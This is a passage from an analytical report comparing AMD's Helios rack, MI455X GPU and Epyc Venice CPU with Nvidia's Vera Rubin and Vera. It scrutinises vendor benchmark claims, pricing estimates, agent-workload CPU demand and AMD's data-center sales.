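AMD also claims the highest throughput at low, medium and high interactivity in its Helios launch announcement. It based this claim on modeling with the same workload, so it probably assumed a discount smaller than 23%. If the real racks turn out to be equally fast, customers would need the full 23% discount to get what AMD advertises.

The workload is a reasonable choice. Nvidia uses Kimi K2 Thinking, with 32,000 input tokens and 8,000 output tokens, to support its claim that Vera Rubin generates tokens at a tenth of the cost of its predecessor, the GB200 NVL72. AMD could therefore use a performance curve that Nvidia had already published. That curve is a projection. If it assumed the original memory bandwidth, real Vera Rubin racks could be up to 13% slower in decode than it shows, and AMD's claim would understate Helios's relative performance.

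AMD's model covers only one workload, which is a poor match for coding agents. It assumes four input tokens for every output token. In SemiAnalysis's recordings, the median request had 140,000 input tokens and the median answer only 396. Most of the input was also text the system had already processed, so the work would consist largely of storing, finding and moving caches. AMD's model gives little indication of how well Helios does that.

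It is also unclear how AMD combined its results. AMD says the 30% is based on "aggregate throughput" across three interactivity levels, but different ways of aggregating can give very different answers. Suppose Nvidia's rack produced 10,000, 5,000 and 1,000 tokens a second at the three levels, and AMD's produced 11,000, 6,000 and 2,000. Adding up the tokens gives AMD a lead of 19%. Averaging the three ratios gives 43%, because it gives the doubling at the fastest level the same weight as the 10% gain at the slowest.

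### Rack price and running cost

The research firm Bernstein estimates the price of a Vera Rubin rack at $9.1 million, according to a headline in Wccftech's *NVIDIA Shows Next-Gen Vera Rubin Superchip For The First Time*. A reliable price for Helios is harder to find. AMD calls the rack a reference design, so the price will depend on the server maker and the size of the order. If hourly prices were proportional to rack prices and both racks were equally fast, Helios would have to cost about $7 million to deliver 30% more tokens per dollar than Vera Rubin.

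AMD's large memory makes such a discount harder to offer. Bernstein expects HBM4 to reach $53 a gigabyte. At that price, the memory would cost $1.65 million in a Helios rack and $1.1 million in Nvidia's. AMD may pay less per gigabyte because its memory runs more slowly, but it would have to pay a third less per gigabyte than Nvidia to spend the same amount per rack. AMD also buys more logic silicon per GPU than Nvidia does, made on a newer process. It could still charge less than Nvidia by accepting a lower profit margin.

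Among the smaller costs, Shan and colleagues estimate that the copper backplane and the cables inside the compute trays together cost about $69,000 per rack. They estimate that scale-out networking costs about $8,000 per GPU, or $576,000 per rack, in a cluster of 131,000 GPUs with two cards per GPU.

The best public estimate of running costs covers only Nvidia's hardware. Ibarra and colleagues put the cost of owning and operating a Rubin GPU at $3.57 an hour, compared with $1.84 for the GB200 and $2.36 for the GB300. The estimate includes the hardware, electricity and data center, but no profit for a cloud company, so rental prices would be higher. At that rate, 72 GPUs would cost $2.25 million a year. A $9.1 million rack would take four years to pay off at that amount even if electricity were free, so SemiAnalysis either assumes a lower purchase price or expects owners to keep the rack for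 longer.

At equal throughput, Helios would have to cost at most $2.75 per GPU-hour to reach AMD's 30% figure. SemiAnalysis calls Helios competitive on total cost but shares its estimate only with paying subscribers. All these figures exclude the share warrants AMD has granted OpenAI and Meta, which could offset much of what those two customers pay.

### How 2.9 times the bandwidth can become 34 times the throughput

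AMD's largest claimed speedup is over the MI455X's own predecessor. AMD ran DeepSeek V4 Flash, an open Chinese model, in FP4 on both chips and claims 34 times the token throughput on the MI455X. The new chip has 4 times the peak FP4 arithmetic and 2.9 times the memory bandwidth, which explains little of that gain. Better software and the larger scale-up network may contribute, but the interactivity level chosen for the comparison could explain nearly all of it.

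For example, suppose the older chip needs 5 milliseconds per step to read the model's weights, plus 0.1 milliseconds to read each user's cache. With 50 users, a step takes 10 milliseconds, so each user gets 100 tokens a second and the chip produces 5,000 in total. Even with almost no users, it can't exceed 200 tokens a second per user, because reading the weights alone takes 5 milliseconds.

Now suppose the new chip does both kinds of reading 2.9 times as fast and is otherwise identical:

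| Speed for each user | Older chip, total tokens per second | New chip, total tokens per second | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 tokens/s | 9,000 | 28,000 | 3.1 |
| 100 tokens/s | 5,000 | 24,000 | 4.8 |
| 150 tokens/s | 2,500 | 21,500 | 8.6 |
| 180 tokens/s | 1,000 | 20,000 | 20 |
| 188 tokens/s | 600 | 19,600 | 33 |

At 188 tokens a second, each step lasts 5.3 milliseconds. The older chip takes 5 milliseconds to read the weights, which leaves time for about three users. The new chip reads them in 1.7 milliseconds, which leaves time for 104. The ratio of users passes 34 at a slightly higher speed and grows without limit as the older chip approaches its maximum of 200 tokens a second.

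In general, if x is the required speed as a fraction of the older chip's maximum, the ratio in this example is:

(2.9 − x) ÷ (1 − x)

The new chip's throughput also falls at higher speeds, from 28,000 tokens a second to 19,600. An operator who wants very fast responses gains a lot, since the older chip could hardly provide them. But one who keeps serving users at 20 tokens a second gets about three times the old chip's output in this example. The smallest gain in AMD's results is fourfold, the same as the increase in peak FP4 arithmetic. That is plausible for large batches, which keep the arithmetic units busier.

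Nvidia's results show the same effect. CoreWeave, a cloud company, tested an early Vera Rubin rack, and Ibarra and colleagues compared the results with their own measurements of the GB300 NVL72. Per megawatt, Vera Rubin produced nearly twice as many tokens at speeds up to 100 tokens a second per user, and about four times as many at 200. At 300 the ratio was 5.4, which Ibarra and colleagues attribute to the GB300 being at the limit of the speeds it could reach.

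In March 2026, Nvidia advertised a 50-fold gain in tokens per watt for the GB300 over the older Hopper generation. AMD objected that the comparison with its own chips mixed operating modes, and said the MI355X often matched or beat the GB300 when the modes were the same. But when AMD launched Helios in July, it led with the ratio most favorable to its own product.

### InferenceX, MLPerf and the measured results

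*InferenceX v2* (Patel, Quilici and Shan, 2026) describes InferenceX, an open-source benchmark that SemiAnalysis runs continuously on hundreds of chips with popular inference software. For each combination of chip, model and software, it tests many settings and plots throughput per GPU against interactivity. Readers can then compare two systems at any level of interactivity that both can reach, which makes it harder for a company to rely on one favorable result. SemiAnalysis also tests whether the answers are correct, since a faulty kernel can produce wrong ones quickly.

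Its standard tests send single requests of random data, either 1,000 or 8,000 tokens long, with 1,000-token responses, so the system never has to keep a conversation's cache for later. AgentX, the newer test, replays the recorded coding sessions at different levels of traffic, including the pauses while a person thinks or a tool runs. It should be a better test of both racks because it stresses CPU memory and networking as well as the GPUs.

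For MLPerf, a benchmark from the industry association MLCommons, companies submit results for their own systems on a common set of tests, in rounds a few months apart. The common tests make results easier to check, but companies choose which tests to enter and how much hardware to use. The Decoder's *Nvidia sets new MLPerf records with 288 GPUs* (2026) describes the April results from Nvidia, AMD and Intel as only partly comparable for this reason.

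MLCommons released the next round, version 6.1, on 16 September 2026. It included the first MLPerf Inference results for the Vera Rubin NVL72, which NVIDIA's *MLPerf Benchmarks* describes as leading. AMD entered five workloads, including DeepSeek-R1 and a video generator, and "introduced a new GPU with validated performance", according to *Posts by Neha Mathews* (Mathews, 2026). The new GPU could be either the MI455X or the MI350P, the smaller card that AMD launched on the same day as the MI455X, so we can't safely count this as a test of Helios.

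CoreWeave's test from July remains the most detailed measurement of Vera Rubin. It ran DeepSeek-R1 with 8,000 input tokens and 1,000 output tokens on a pre-production Dell rack that was not networked to other racks. Ibarra and colleagues had not verified the results independently. Nvidia's main claim from the test was that Vera Rubin produced ten times as many tokens per megawatt as the GB200 NVL72, but this applies at about 150 tokens a second per user and uses GB200 results from 2025, when that rack's software was much less mature. At 350 tokens a second per user, a speed that neither older Nvidia rack could reach, Vera Rubin produced about 70,700 tokens a second per megawatt. Ibarra and colleagues put the cost at $4.18 per million output tokens.

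Most of the known performance figures for the MI455X come from AMD. Ibarra and colleagues criticize the company for basing some of them on gpt-oss-120b, an older open model from OpenAI. At 4 bits per weight, its 120 billion weights take up about 60 gigabytes. The model fits easily on one MI455X, so it is a poor test of how well 72 of them work together.

According to SemiAnalysis' *InferenceX Articles*, Nvidia has committed to providing InferenceX results for Vera Rubin in the third quarter of 2026, and AMD has committed to submitting a full 72-GPU MI455X system during the year. Comparing them on the same model, at the same speeds per user, would replace the modeled half of AMD's 30% claim with measurements, but the other half depends on what customers pay.

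## The Epyc Venice processor and AMD's claims against Nvidia's Vera

AMD's *World’s Best Server CPU Portfolio for the Agentic Era* describes Venice, the sixth-generation Epyc, as a processor for hosting GPUs, running the tools that AI agents use, and doing general server work. Its cores use the new Zen 6 design, and TSMC makes them on a 2-nanometer process.

The cores come in two types. Dense cores, called Zen 6c, run the same programs as standard Zen 6 cores, but they are more compact and run more slowly when the whole chip is busy. Tom's Hardware's *AMD’s 256-core Epyc 9996 ‘Venice’ claims up to a 3.4x jump* reports that AMD puts 32 dense cores on a die, so the 256-core Epyc 9996 needs eight such dies. Chips with standard cores have at most 128, and the fastest have 96. These are four of the models:

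| Model | Cores / threads | Base / maximum clock | L3 cache | Rated power | Main use |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Epyc 9996 | 256 / 512 | 2.55 / 4.1 GHz | 1,024 MB | 600 W | Many agents or virtual machines |
| Epyc 9756 | 128 / 256 | 3.15 / 4.0 GHz | 512 MB | 500 W | General server work |
| Epyc 9686F | 96 / 192 | 3.4 / 5.0 GHz | 384 MB | 500 W | GPU hosts |
| Epyc 9G76 | 96 / 192 | 3.4 / 4.8 GHz | 384 MB | 500 W | GPU hosts, including Helios |

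Each core can run two threads (streams of instructions) at once, a technique called simultaneous multithreading. When one thread waits for data from memory, the core can work on the other. But the two threads share the core's arithmetic units and caches, so a second thread adds much less speed than a second core would.

AMD's figure for memory bandwidth comes from 16 channels, each of which moves 8 bytes per transfer:

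16 × 8 bytes × 12.8 billion transfers a second = 1.6 terabytes a second

This peak requires MRDIMMs, memory modules that read two groups of chips at once and interleave the data. With ordinary DDR5 modules, which run at 8 billion transfers a second, the peak falls to 1.0 terabytes a second. AMD used ordinary modules for its tests of agent software.

### What Nvidia designed Vera for

Vera has 88 Nvidia-designed cores, called Olympus, and runs two threads per core, for a total of 176. The cores use the Arm instruction set, while Venice uses x86, as does most existing server software.

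Nvidia argues that processors for cloud companies have gained cores faster than speed per core, and that agents need the speed. An agent often must wait for one tool to finish before its model can decide on the next step. If a model takes six seconds to generate a command and the CPU takes four seconds to run it, a CPU with 20% faster cores cuts the total from 10 seconds to 9.3. Extra cores would not speed up this agent if the command runs on a single thread, but they would let the server run more agents at once.

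Olympus cores can decode ten instructions per clock cycle and have a lot of circuitry for predicting which way a program will branch. All 88 cores share one mesh on a single die. Nvidia says data moves between them 50% faster than on CPUs that spread their cores over several dies, as Venice does.

Vera uses LPDDR5X, a low-power memory common in phones and laptops. According to Nvidia, it provides up to 1.2 terabytes a second of bandwidth and typically uses less than 30 watts, compared with well over 100 watts for DDR5. MRDIMMs can use even more.

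Nvidia's main performance claim is that Vera runs agents' sandboxes (isolated workspaces for code) more than 1.8 times as fast as "the latest x86 CPU". AMD cites the Nvidia post containing this claim in its launch footnotes, so the post is older than the Venice launch, and Nvidia almost certainly compared Vera with an earlier chip.

### Agents per watt, per dollar and per rack

At the launch, AMD claimed that Venice enables "the most agents per watt, per dollar and per rack". It based this claim on thread counts, which AMD describes in its footnotes as "a proxy under a consistent theoretical workload", and did not run agents to test it.

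For agents per watt, AMD compares a 256-core Venice chip at 400 watts with Vera at 450:

512 threads ÷ 400 watts = 1.28 threads per watt

176 threads ÷ 450 watts = 0.39 threads per watt

Venice therefore has about 3.3 times as many threads per watt. But the 400-watt chip is not the 9996, which AMD rates at 600 watts. StorageReview's *AMD 6th Gen EPYC Venice* identifies it as a different 256-core model, the Epyc 9956. Vera's power limit is adjustable too, from 250 to 450 watts, and AMD used the top of that range. The ratio depends heavily on these choices:

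| Venice | Vera | Venice's threads per watt relative to Vera |
|---|---|---|
| 400 W | 450 W | 3.3 times |
| 600 W | 450 W | 2.2 times |
| 400 W | 250 W | 1.8 times |
| 600 W | 250 W | 1.2 times |

Venice leads in every case, but by much less when both chips run at the low or the high end of their power range.

AMD used to quote thermal design power (TDP), the amount of heat server makers have to remove. For Venice it quotes "Default CPU Power", the total power for the compute and input/output dies at a stated performance target. AMD's per-watt claim uses Default CPU Power for Venice and TDP for every other chip. AMD considers the two ratings comparable, but neither is a measurement of the power a chip uses while running agents.

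The claim about agents per rack assumes a 100-kilowatt rack filled with two-processor servers. AMD's *Performance Projections Methodology* (2026) estimates that a Venice server uses 1.41 times the power of a Vera server, so the rack can power 0.71 times as many. Each Venice server has 2.9 times the cores of a Vera server, which gives about 2.06 times the cores per rack. AMD rounds less and gets 2.08. AMD names the 9996 in the footnote, and the estimate of 41% more power only makes sense for a 600-watt chip, so its per-watt and per-rack claims concern different processors.

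The gap is smaller between physical racks. AMD's *Agentic AI Needs Rack-Scale CPU Performance* (2026) lists over 36,000 cores for a liquid-cooled Venice rack and 22,500 for a Vera rack, a ratio of 1.6. The Vera figure is for a rack with up to 256 chips. At 450 watts each, 256 chips alone would use 115 kilowatts, more than AMD's model allows for the whole rack.

Intel can match AMD's core count. Futurum Group's *Can AMD EPYC Extend Its Lead Over Vera and Xeon* points out that AMD compared Venice with a 128-core Xeon instead of Intel's 288-core model, and that an Intel rack already reaches 36,864 cores. Those Intel cores run only one thread each, so AMD still leads in thread count.

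For its per-dollar claim, AMD divided threads by list price for Venice, the previous Epyc generation and Intel's Xeon 6. The comparison doesn't include Vera, so a customer can't use it to judge Vera's price.

### How well threads predict agent work

An agent needs a CPU thread only while a tool is running. While the model generates the next command, the agent's workspace takes up memory but almost no CPU time. If each agent calls a tool every 20 seconds and a thread needs two seconds per call, one thread can serve up to ten agents. If the thread is half as fast, it can serve only five. Nvidia claims an advantage in the speed of each thread, which a thread count doesn't measure.

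AMD's *Agentic AI* (2026) describes a more realistic test. AMD engineers gave tasks to a frontier model, recorded the commands it issued, and replayed them on several processors without the model. The recordings cover five kinds of work: software development, compressing and searching text, security, image processing, and preparing documents for search. The engineers ran all five at once and added sessions until each processor could do no more work.

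The results provide a check on AMD's method of counting threads:

| Epyc 9996 compared with | Ratio of threads | Ratio of measured throughput |
|---|---|---|
| Epyc 9965, AMD's previous 192-core chip | 1.3 | 1.5 |
| Intel Xeon 6980P | 2.0 | 2.5 |
| Amazon Graviton5 | 2.7 | 1.8 |

The thread count understates AMD's lead over Intel but overstates its lead over Graviton5 by half. Graviton5 is an Arm processor with one thread per core, and each thread does more work than a Venice thread. Vera runs two threads per core, so its result could be quite different, but the test shows that thread count is a poor guide to the relative performance of different designs.

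AMD did not include Vera in the test, and according to Tom's Hardware, it did not yet have one in June. The 9996 also ran at 600 watts, so the test doesn't support the 400-watt figure behind the per-watt claim.

### From 3.3 times in a model to 2.2 times in a test

In June 2026, AMD claimed that a Venice rack would do 3.3 times the work of a Vera rack with the same power. The figure came from a company model with several layers of estimates. To estimate Vera's performance, AMD multiplied its own results for Grace, Nvidia's previous CPU, by 1.63, the average improvement that the benchmarking site Phoronix had found in Vera. It estimated Venice at 1.7 times the older Epyc 9965. The 3.3 is an average of six workloads, with ratios from 2.4 for general computing to 4.05 for a database.

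HotHardware's *AMD Claims 256-Core Zen 6 EPYC CPU Smokes NVIDIA Vera* called the comparisons "plausible, but not real-world". The numbers are also inconsistent. For general computing, AMD's model gives Venice 2.4 times Vera's performance with 2.08 times the cores, which makes each dense core 15% faster than a Vera core. Yet the same document puts the cores in the 96-core Venice only 11% ahead of Vera's, although they should be faster than the dense ones.

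Better data became available in July, when Nvidia published a white paper on Vera and the chip's results in SPEC CPU 2026, a set of real programs from an industry consortium (Quartz, 2026). AMD then put two versions of Venice through the integer rate test, which runs many copies of each program at once. Both companies used two-processor systems and version 15.2 of GCC, a common open-source compiler.

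Tom's Hardware's *AMD exec was ‘very happy’ to see Nvidia‘s Vera performance results* (2026) gives the scores. The last two rows are calculated from them:

| | Epyc 9996 | 96-core Venice | Vera |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rated power of each chip | 600 W | 600 W | 450 W |
| Score, two chips | 2,070 | 1,210 | 925 |
| Score per core | 4.0 | 6.3 | 5.3 |
| Score per watt of rated power | 1.7 | 1.0 | 1.0 |

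These are company measurements. SPEC requires the label "estimated" because neither company had submitted its results for review, but they come from real runs.

The dense Venice does 2.2 times as much work as Vera, with 2.9 times the cores. Each of its cores is 23% slower than Vera's, whereas the June model implied they would be 15% faster. Dividing the measured ratio by AMD's estimate of server power gives about 1.6 times the work per rack, compared with 2.4 in the model. The model used an older version of the SPEC tests, which may account for some of the difference. AMD's product page still shows the comparison from the model.

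In AMD's tests, the 96-core Venice's cores are 20% faster than Vera's. (Tom's Hardware calculates 18.8%, but from rounded scores.) AMD ran the chip at 600 watts, while the 9686F that customers can buy is rated at 500, so some of that lead may come from the extra power. By AMD's scores, the 18 processors in a Helios rack would still provide about a third less integer throughput than the 36 in Nvidia's rack.

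AMD published more results in a September white paper. TweakTown's *AMD claims its EPYC Venice CPU beats NVIDIA Vera* (2026) reports a lead of up to 3.4 times over Vera, well above the SPEC result. But Tom's Hardware's *AMD shares first official benchmarks for EPYC 'Venice' CPUs, targets Nvidia* reports that AMD mixed data from different sources and sometimes from different major versions of GCC. A newer compiler can noticeably speed up the same chip, so the July SPEC scores are the safer comparison.

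### Outside tests of Vera and Venice

Phoronix ran the first outside tests of Vera in May 2026. It worked at Nvidia's headquarters and used tests that Nvidia had selected, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia offers restricted access to Vera CPU*. An AI-generated summary, gentic.news' *NVIDIA Vera CPU Benchmarks*, puts Vera 55% ahead of Intel's Xeon 6980P and 10% ahead of AMD's Epyc 9575F, a 64-core chip from the generation before Venice.

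Phoronix also measured memory bandwidth with STREAM Triad, a test that reads two arrays and writes a third. Nvidia reports that Vera sustained 90% of its rated peak bandwidth and over four times as much bandwidth per core as x86 processors.

For its own comparison in July, Nvidia chose the 128-core Epyc 9755. ServeTheHome's *Normalizing NVIDIA Vera Benchmarks to AMD EPYC Turin A Framework* objects that AMD sells older chips that are closer to Vera in core count or speed. Nvidia also compiled the tests for AMD's chip with GCC, while the official results that AMD submits use compilers tuned more closely to its processors. Nvidia's score for the 9755 differed from the official one by about 16%.

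When ServeTheHome used official results for the faster 9575F, Vera's lead per core shrank to between 6 and 10%, consistent with Phoronix's 10%. That is a modest lead for a 2026 chip over one from 2024, but the comparison favors AMD because it uses Nvidia's GCC results and AMD's best results. Both companies used GCC in the July comparison between Venice and Vera, so an official submission could widen AMD's lead.

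Tom's Hardware tested both new chips in the autumn. *Benchmarking Nvidia’s Vera CPU for the data center*, published on 30 October, compared Vera with Intel's Granite Rapids and AMD's older Epyc generation, Turin. Vera had the highest memory bandwidth and excellent results in Python, the language of much agent software. According to the review, no standard benchmark yet measures a CPU's part in a complete agent workload.

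Eleven days later, the same outlet reached a different ranking with AMD's new generation. Tom's Hardware's *AMD Zen 6 EPYC ‘Venice’ deep dive and benchmarking* concludes that the Epyc 9686F "outclasses Nvidia’s Vera". The tests included Python, memory, compression, Java, databases and compiling code. Two 9996 chips were up to 93% faster than AMD's previous generation. These tests are the strongest evidence for AMD's claim of faster cores, because an outside laboratory ran them on a model that AMD sells.

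### Which chip suits which work

The dense Venice is the better choice for an operator who wants to run as many sandboxes as possible on a fixed power supply. In the July SPEC results, it does 68% more work than Vera per watt of rated processor power. Vera's memory is more efficient, so AMD's lead falls to about 53% if 30 watts are added for each Vera and 100 for each Venice, following Nvidia's figures. Venice's advantage comes from running many cores at moderate speeds, because a core's power use rises faster than its clock speed.

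The 96-core Venice has this tradeoff. It is the faster chip when a single agent is waiting on a tool or a GPU is waiting on its host. But in AMD's own test it did no more work per watt than Vera, and about 10% less after the same adjustment for memory. An operator who needs fast cores but has little power to spare may therefore prefer Vera.

For work that moves a lot of data, the memory modules matter as much as the processor. Vera has a peak bandwidth of 13.6 gigabytes a second per core. The 96-core Venice has 17.1 with MRDIMMs but 10.7 with ordinary modules, and the 9996 has 6.4 even with MRDIMMs. DoNews' *AMD发布EPYC 9996处理器*, a machine-written brief on AMD's white paper, reports that a 96-core Venice had 18% more bandwidth than Vera in the STREAM Triad benchmark. If Vera sustains 90% of its peak, that result would be plausible with MRDIMMs and impossible with ordinary modules.

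Software compatibility can matter more than these differences. In its white paper, AMD (2026) argues that agents mostly call existing programs, and that moving those from x86 to Arm means rebuilding and retesting them. That is significant work for a bank with decades of its own code. The argument is much weaker for a coding agent that uses Python, Git and common Linux tools, which already run on Arm.

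AMD plans to release Verano, a closer competitor to Vera, in the second half of 2027. This processor for GPU hosts will have up to 72 cores, a maximum clock speed of 5 gigahertz and the same type of low-power memory that Nvidia uses.

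## Whether AI agents shift data-center demand toward CPUs

In its plans for Venice, AMD assumes that AI agents need many more CPUs than chatbots did. Mark Papermaster, AMD's technology chief, argued this at the RAISE Summit in Paris in July 2026, two weeks before the launch. With agents, "you're actually using more and more CPU," he said, according to The Next Web's *AMD’s CTO*. He cited roughly four times the CPU work, without a clear baseline.

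Papermaster argues that companies run many agents at once, which start sub-agents for particular skills and accumulate context. The software that coordinates all this runs on CPUs, he says, as do most of the tools, such as code, databases and sandboxes. In an interview at the same event, transcribed in *Mark Papermaster, AMD* (2026), he said customers now want to automate whole processes, so "you need different computing engines, and they need to work together". He therefore expects agents to increase demand for both kinds of chip.

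AMD sometimes overstates how much of an agent's work the CPU does. Robert Hormuth, a strategy executive in its data-center group, told SiliconANGLE (2026) that an agent might query a GPU for some complex math, but "the rest of it is planning, checking, kicking off tools, verification and iterating". The model does most of the planning and much of the checking, usually on a GPU.

### One agent task, step by step

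Suppose a user asks a coding agent to fix a bug. The times here are invented but plausible:

| Step | Chip at work | What waits | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| The model reads the bug report and writes a script to reproduce the bug | GPU | The sandbox | 4 s |
| The sandbox runs the script | CPU | The model's conversation | 1 s |
| The model reads the error and edits the code | GPU | The sandbox | 4 s |
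| The sandbox compiles the code and runs the tests | CPU | The model's conversation | 6 s |
| One test fails, and the model asks for the library's documentation | GPU | The sandbox | 2 s |
| A search service finds the page | CPU, in another server | The conversation and the sandbox | 1 s |
| The model corrects its fix | GPU | The sandbox | 2 s |

The GPU runs for 12 seconds and the CPUs for 8, so the CPUs account for 40% of the time. Both can serve other users while they wait, though the waiting task still takes up memory.

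If the model gets faster and the tools don't, the CPU share grows:

| Model speed | GPU time | CPU time | CPU share of total time | CPU seconds per GPU second |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 12 s | 8 s | 40% | 0.7 |
| 2 times | 6 s | 8 s | 57% | 1.3 |
| 4 times | 3 s | 8 s | 73% | 2.7 |
| 10 times | 1.2 s | 8 s | 87% | 6.7 |

Suppose an operator's GPUs become four times as fast, while each task still needs 8 seconds of CPU work. If the operator runs four times as many tasks, it needs four times the CPU capacity. If the number of tasks stays the same, it needs the same CPUs as before and a quarter of the GPUs. The ratio of CPUs to GPUs rises fourfold in both cases, but the operator buys more CPUs only in the first.

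As models get faster, they could also write more reasoning tokens at each step. If a model becomes twice as fast but writes twice as many tokens per step, the CPU share stays at 40%.

### What researchers have measured

Raj, Kundu and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Understanding, Analyzing, and Optimizing Agentic AI Execution*, ran five kinds of agent on two machines, one with a workstation GPU and the other with Nvidia's faster H200. These are the shares of total time that the agents spent outside the model:

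| Agent's work | Workstation GPU | H200 |
|---|---|---|
| Answering questions from a 115-gigabyte document collection | 81–83% | Up to 89% |
| Chemistry with heavy molecules | 85% | 88% |
| Writing and running code | 25–38% | Up to 65% |
| Math with an online calculator | About 12% | About 23% |
| Summarizing web pages (summary step only) | 48–55% | 40–45% |

In four of the five cases, the share rose with the faster GPU, as in the example. For code, it rose from 38% to 65%, as it would if the model ran three times as fast and the tools ran at the same speed. But the machines also had different CPUs, so the GPU may not explain the whole difference.

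The high shares partly reflect the choice of tests. The models had at most 32 billion weights, so they answered quickly. The document search compared each question with the entire collection, while many production systems use much faster approximate methods. Two of the researchers work for Intel, which sells CPUs.

Yuan, Nayak and colleagues (2026) found in *Agentic AI Workload Characterization* that tools played a smaller role on GAIA, a test of general assistant work. They ran the coding agent Claude Code with open models of 27 and 31 billion parameters on two H100 GPUs. Tools took up to 28.7% of the time, mainly because of web searches and page downloads, during which the local CPU mostly waits for the network. Across their five benchmarks, decode took 91 to 98.6% of the model's time.

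*From LLM Inference to Agentic Workloads* (Chang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) is the broadest comparison, covering ten applications and about 118,000 tool calls. In five of the ten applications, tools and their environments took at least as much time as the model. The split varied with the request, the model and the hardware, so no single percentage describes agents in general.

A long tool call doesn't necessarily need many cores. *CPU Micro-Architectural Characteristic Sensitivity Study on CPU-Side Agentic Task Latency* (Adiletta, Ji and colleagues, 2026) recorded an agent's work on 39 terminal tasks and replayed it on a desktop Intel processor. Giving the agent eight cores instead of one cut the median time outside the GPU only from 11.1 to 10.7 seconds. Raising the clock speed from 2.5 to 5.5 gigahertz made a single agent 15% faster and eight simultaneous agents 34% faster. The case for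 256-core chips therefore depends on running many agents at once.

Even then, many cores may sit idle. *AOS-Bench* (Zhu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) gave agents a stream of jobs to manage on a shared machine. Median CPU use stayed below 30% of the available cores while jobs were waiting, so better management could get more work out of existing CPUs. But earlier research described by Adiletta and colleagues found that agent work comes in bursts, and operators need some spare cores for the peaks.

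Data from real services is harder to interpret. *Semantics, Workflows, and Infrastructure* (Zheng, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) analyzed 11.7 million requests on a platform with over 10,000 GPUs. Three of the researchers work at Ant Group, a Chinese technology company. When an agent was making tool calls on its own, the median time from the start of one model call to the start of the next was 8.3 seconds. The median answer across all requests was 188 tokens. At an assumed 50 tokens a second, generating an answer of that length would take 3.8 seconds, leaving about 4.5 seconds for tools, queues and reading the prompt. The study doesn't show how much of that time a CPU was busy.

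The number of CPUs that Meta's personal agent, Muse, needs depends heavily on how many agents can share the same cores. *Meta Muse runs agents on AMD EPYC Turin hosts with two cores* (Roach, 2026) reports that the agents run on 128-core AMD processors, with two cores and 8 gigabytes of memory each. If these are physical cores and Meta reserved them permanently, one processor could host 64 agents, and a million agents would need about 15,600 processors. If each agent were active a tenth of the time and ten could share the same cores, about 1,560 processors would be enough. Memory would then be the limit, because each processor would need 5.1 terabytes for its 640 agents. Chang and colleagues cut memory use by a factor of 4.6 by moving the state of idle sessions elsewhere, and the same reduction here would lower the requirement to 1.1 terabytes.

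### The ratio of CPUs to GPUs

AMD's *Agentic AI Changes the CPU/GPU Equation* (May 2026) put the ratio for chatbots at one CPU for every four to eight GPUs and said agents were moving it toward one to one, and in some cases beyond. *AMD unveils Helion as agentic AI fuels demand for data center CPUs* (Thomas, 2026) reports that Lian Jye Su, an analyst at the research firm Omdia, expects a similar change, from 16 accelerators per CPU to four and eventually one. Both are expectations rather than counts of installed chips.

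AMD's flagship rack, Helios, still has the old ratio of one CPU for every four GPUs, while Nvidia's Vera Rubin rack has one for every two. AMD expects customers to put additional CPUs in separate racks. Reaching a one-to-one ratio would take 54 more CPUs per Helios rack.

Existing clusters differ widely. *SwarmX* (2026), a paper on scheduling agents, describes a production cluster with several million CPU cores and almost 1,000 GPUs. That is at least 2,000 cores per GPU, or about eight of AMD's largest CPUs, although some of those cores may do unrelated work. *Towards Efficient HPC Systems for Agents* (2026) reports that agents used 29.1% of the CPU core-hours and 42.7% of the GPU-hours on Harvard's research cluster. Agents there relied more on GPUs than human users did, probably because many of the jobs the agents submitted were GPU programs.

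The ratio of CPUs to GPUs also doesn't reflect differences between CPUs. Replacing each 64-core processor with a 256-core one quadruples the number of cores per GPU but leaves the ratio of chips unchanged.

### Helion, AMD's CPU rack for agents

AMD introduced a rack for this purpose in October 2026. 박 (2026) calls it Helion in a photo caption in *AMD, 데이터센터 매출 97%↑…리사 수 "내년 매출 80% 이상 성장*. The photo shows Lisa Su presenting a server CPU at that month's Open Compute Project summit in Silicon Valley. Despite the similar name, Helion is a separate design from Helios.

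Helion is a blueprint that server makers can adapt, and AMD plans to contribute it to the Open Compute Project. Thomas describes two examples. A CPU-only rack for large cloud companies has up to 32,768 cores. A rack for ordinary businesses has up to 16 of AMD's MI350P GPU cards and a router that sends each request to a model in the rack or in the cloud.

In November, Kovar reported a larger maximum of 144 Venice processors with nearly 74,000 threads. That is 36,864 cores, while October's figure equals 128 processors with 256 cores each. The two figures probably describe different configurations. A rack with 144 processors could bring almost three Helios racks to one CPU per GPU.

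Udinmwen (2026) notes in *AMD is preparing a massive overhaul of the data center rack* that AMD's presentation gave no details on power and cooling. Thomas reports that the design supports both air and liquid cooling. At 600 watts each, 144 processors alone would draw 86 kilowatts, far more than most existing data centers can supply to one rack.

Separate CPU racks also create network traffic, because each tool result must travel back to the GPUs. Analysts told Thomas that separation could keep GPUs busier, but that the network could complicate installation and offset some of the savings. AMD lists up to 102 terabits a second of network bandwidth for Helion and has not explained how it calculates the figure. Server makers planned to ship the first systems in the last quarter of 2026, too late to affect the sales AMD reported in November.

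### AMD's server sales

AMD (2026) said in August that its data-center revenue had more than doubled in the second quarter. In the third quarter, it reached $8.5 billion, up 97% from $4.3 billion a year earlier (Constellation Research, *AMD's data center, PC units shine in Q3*, 2025). This total includes CPUs and GPUs. Kovar reports that server sales to cloud companies and to other businesses each more than doubled. AMD had forecast growth of more than 80%.

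If server sales grew by more than 100% and the division's total by 97%, the rest of the division, mainly GPUs, must have grown by less than 97%. CPUs were therefore the faster-growing part of AMD's data-center business that quarter. This could easily reverse, because most of the Helios racks that customers have ordered had not yet shipped.

Su told analysts that cloud companies had added "significant EPYC capacity" for agents. Most of these processors were from the generation before Venice, which only began shipping for revenue during the quarter. But agents don't account for all of the growth. OpenAI, for example, chose AMD processors to host its own custom accelerators. AMD may also have gained customers from Intel. Huxiu's *云端Agent兴起或将催生Agentic CPU新品类* (2026) reports that Intel's chief executive said the company could supply only half of its customers. The published sales figures don't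 separate these causes.

AMD expects server revenue to double again in 2027, Wheatley (2026) reports in *AMD beats expectations as agentic AI sparks its data center revenue growth*.

### How AMD's forecast grew

AMD raised its forecast for the server CPU market twice in 2026:

| Forecast | Annual growth | Market in 2030 |
|---|---|---|
| Before May 2026 | 18% | About $60 billion, implied |
| May 2026 | More than 35% | More than $120 billion |
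| July 2026 | More than 50% | $220 billion |

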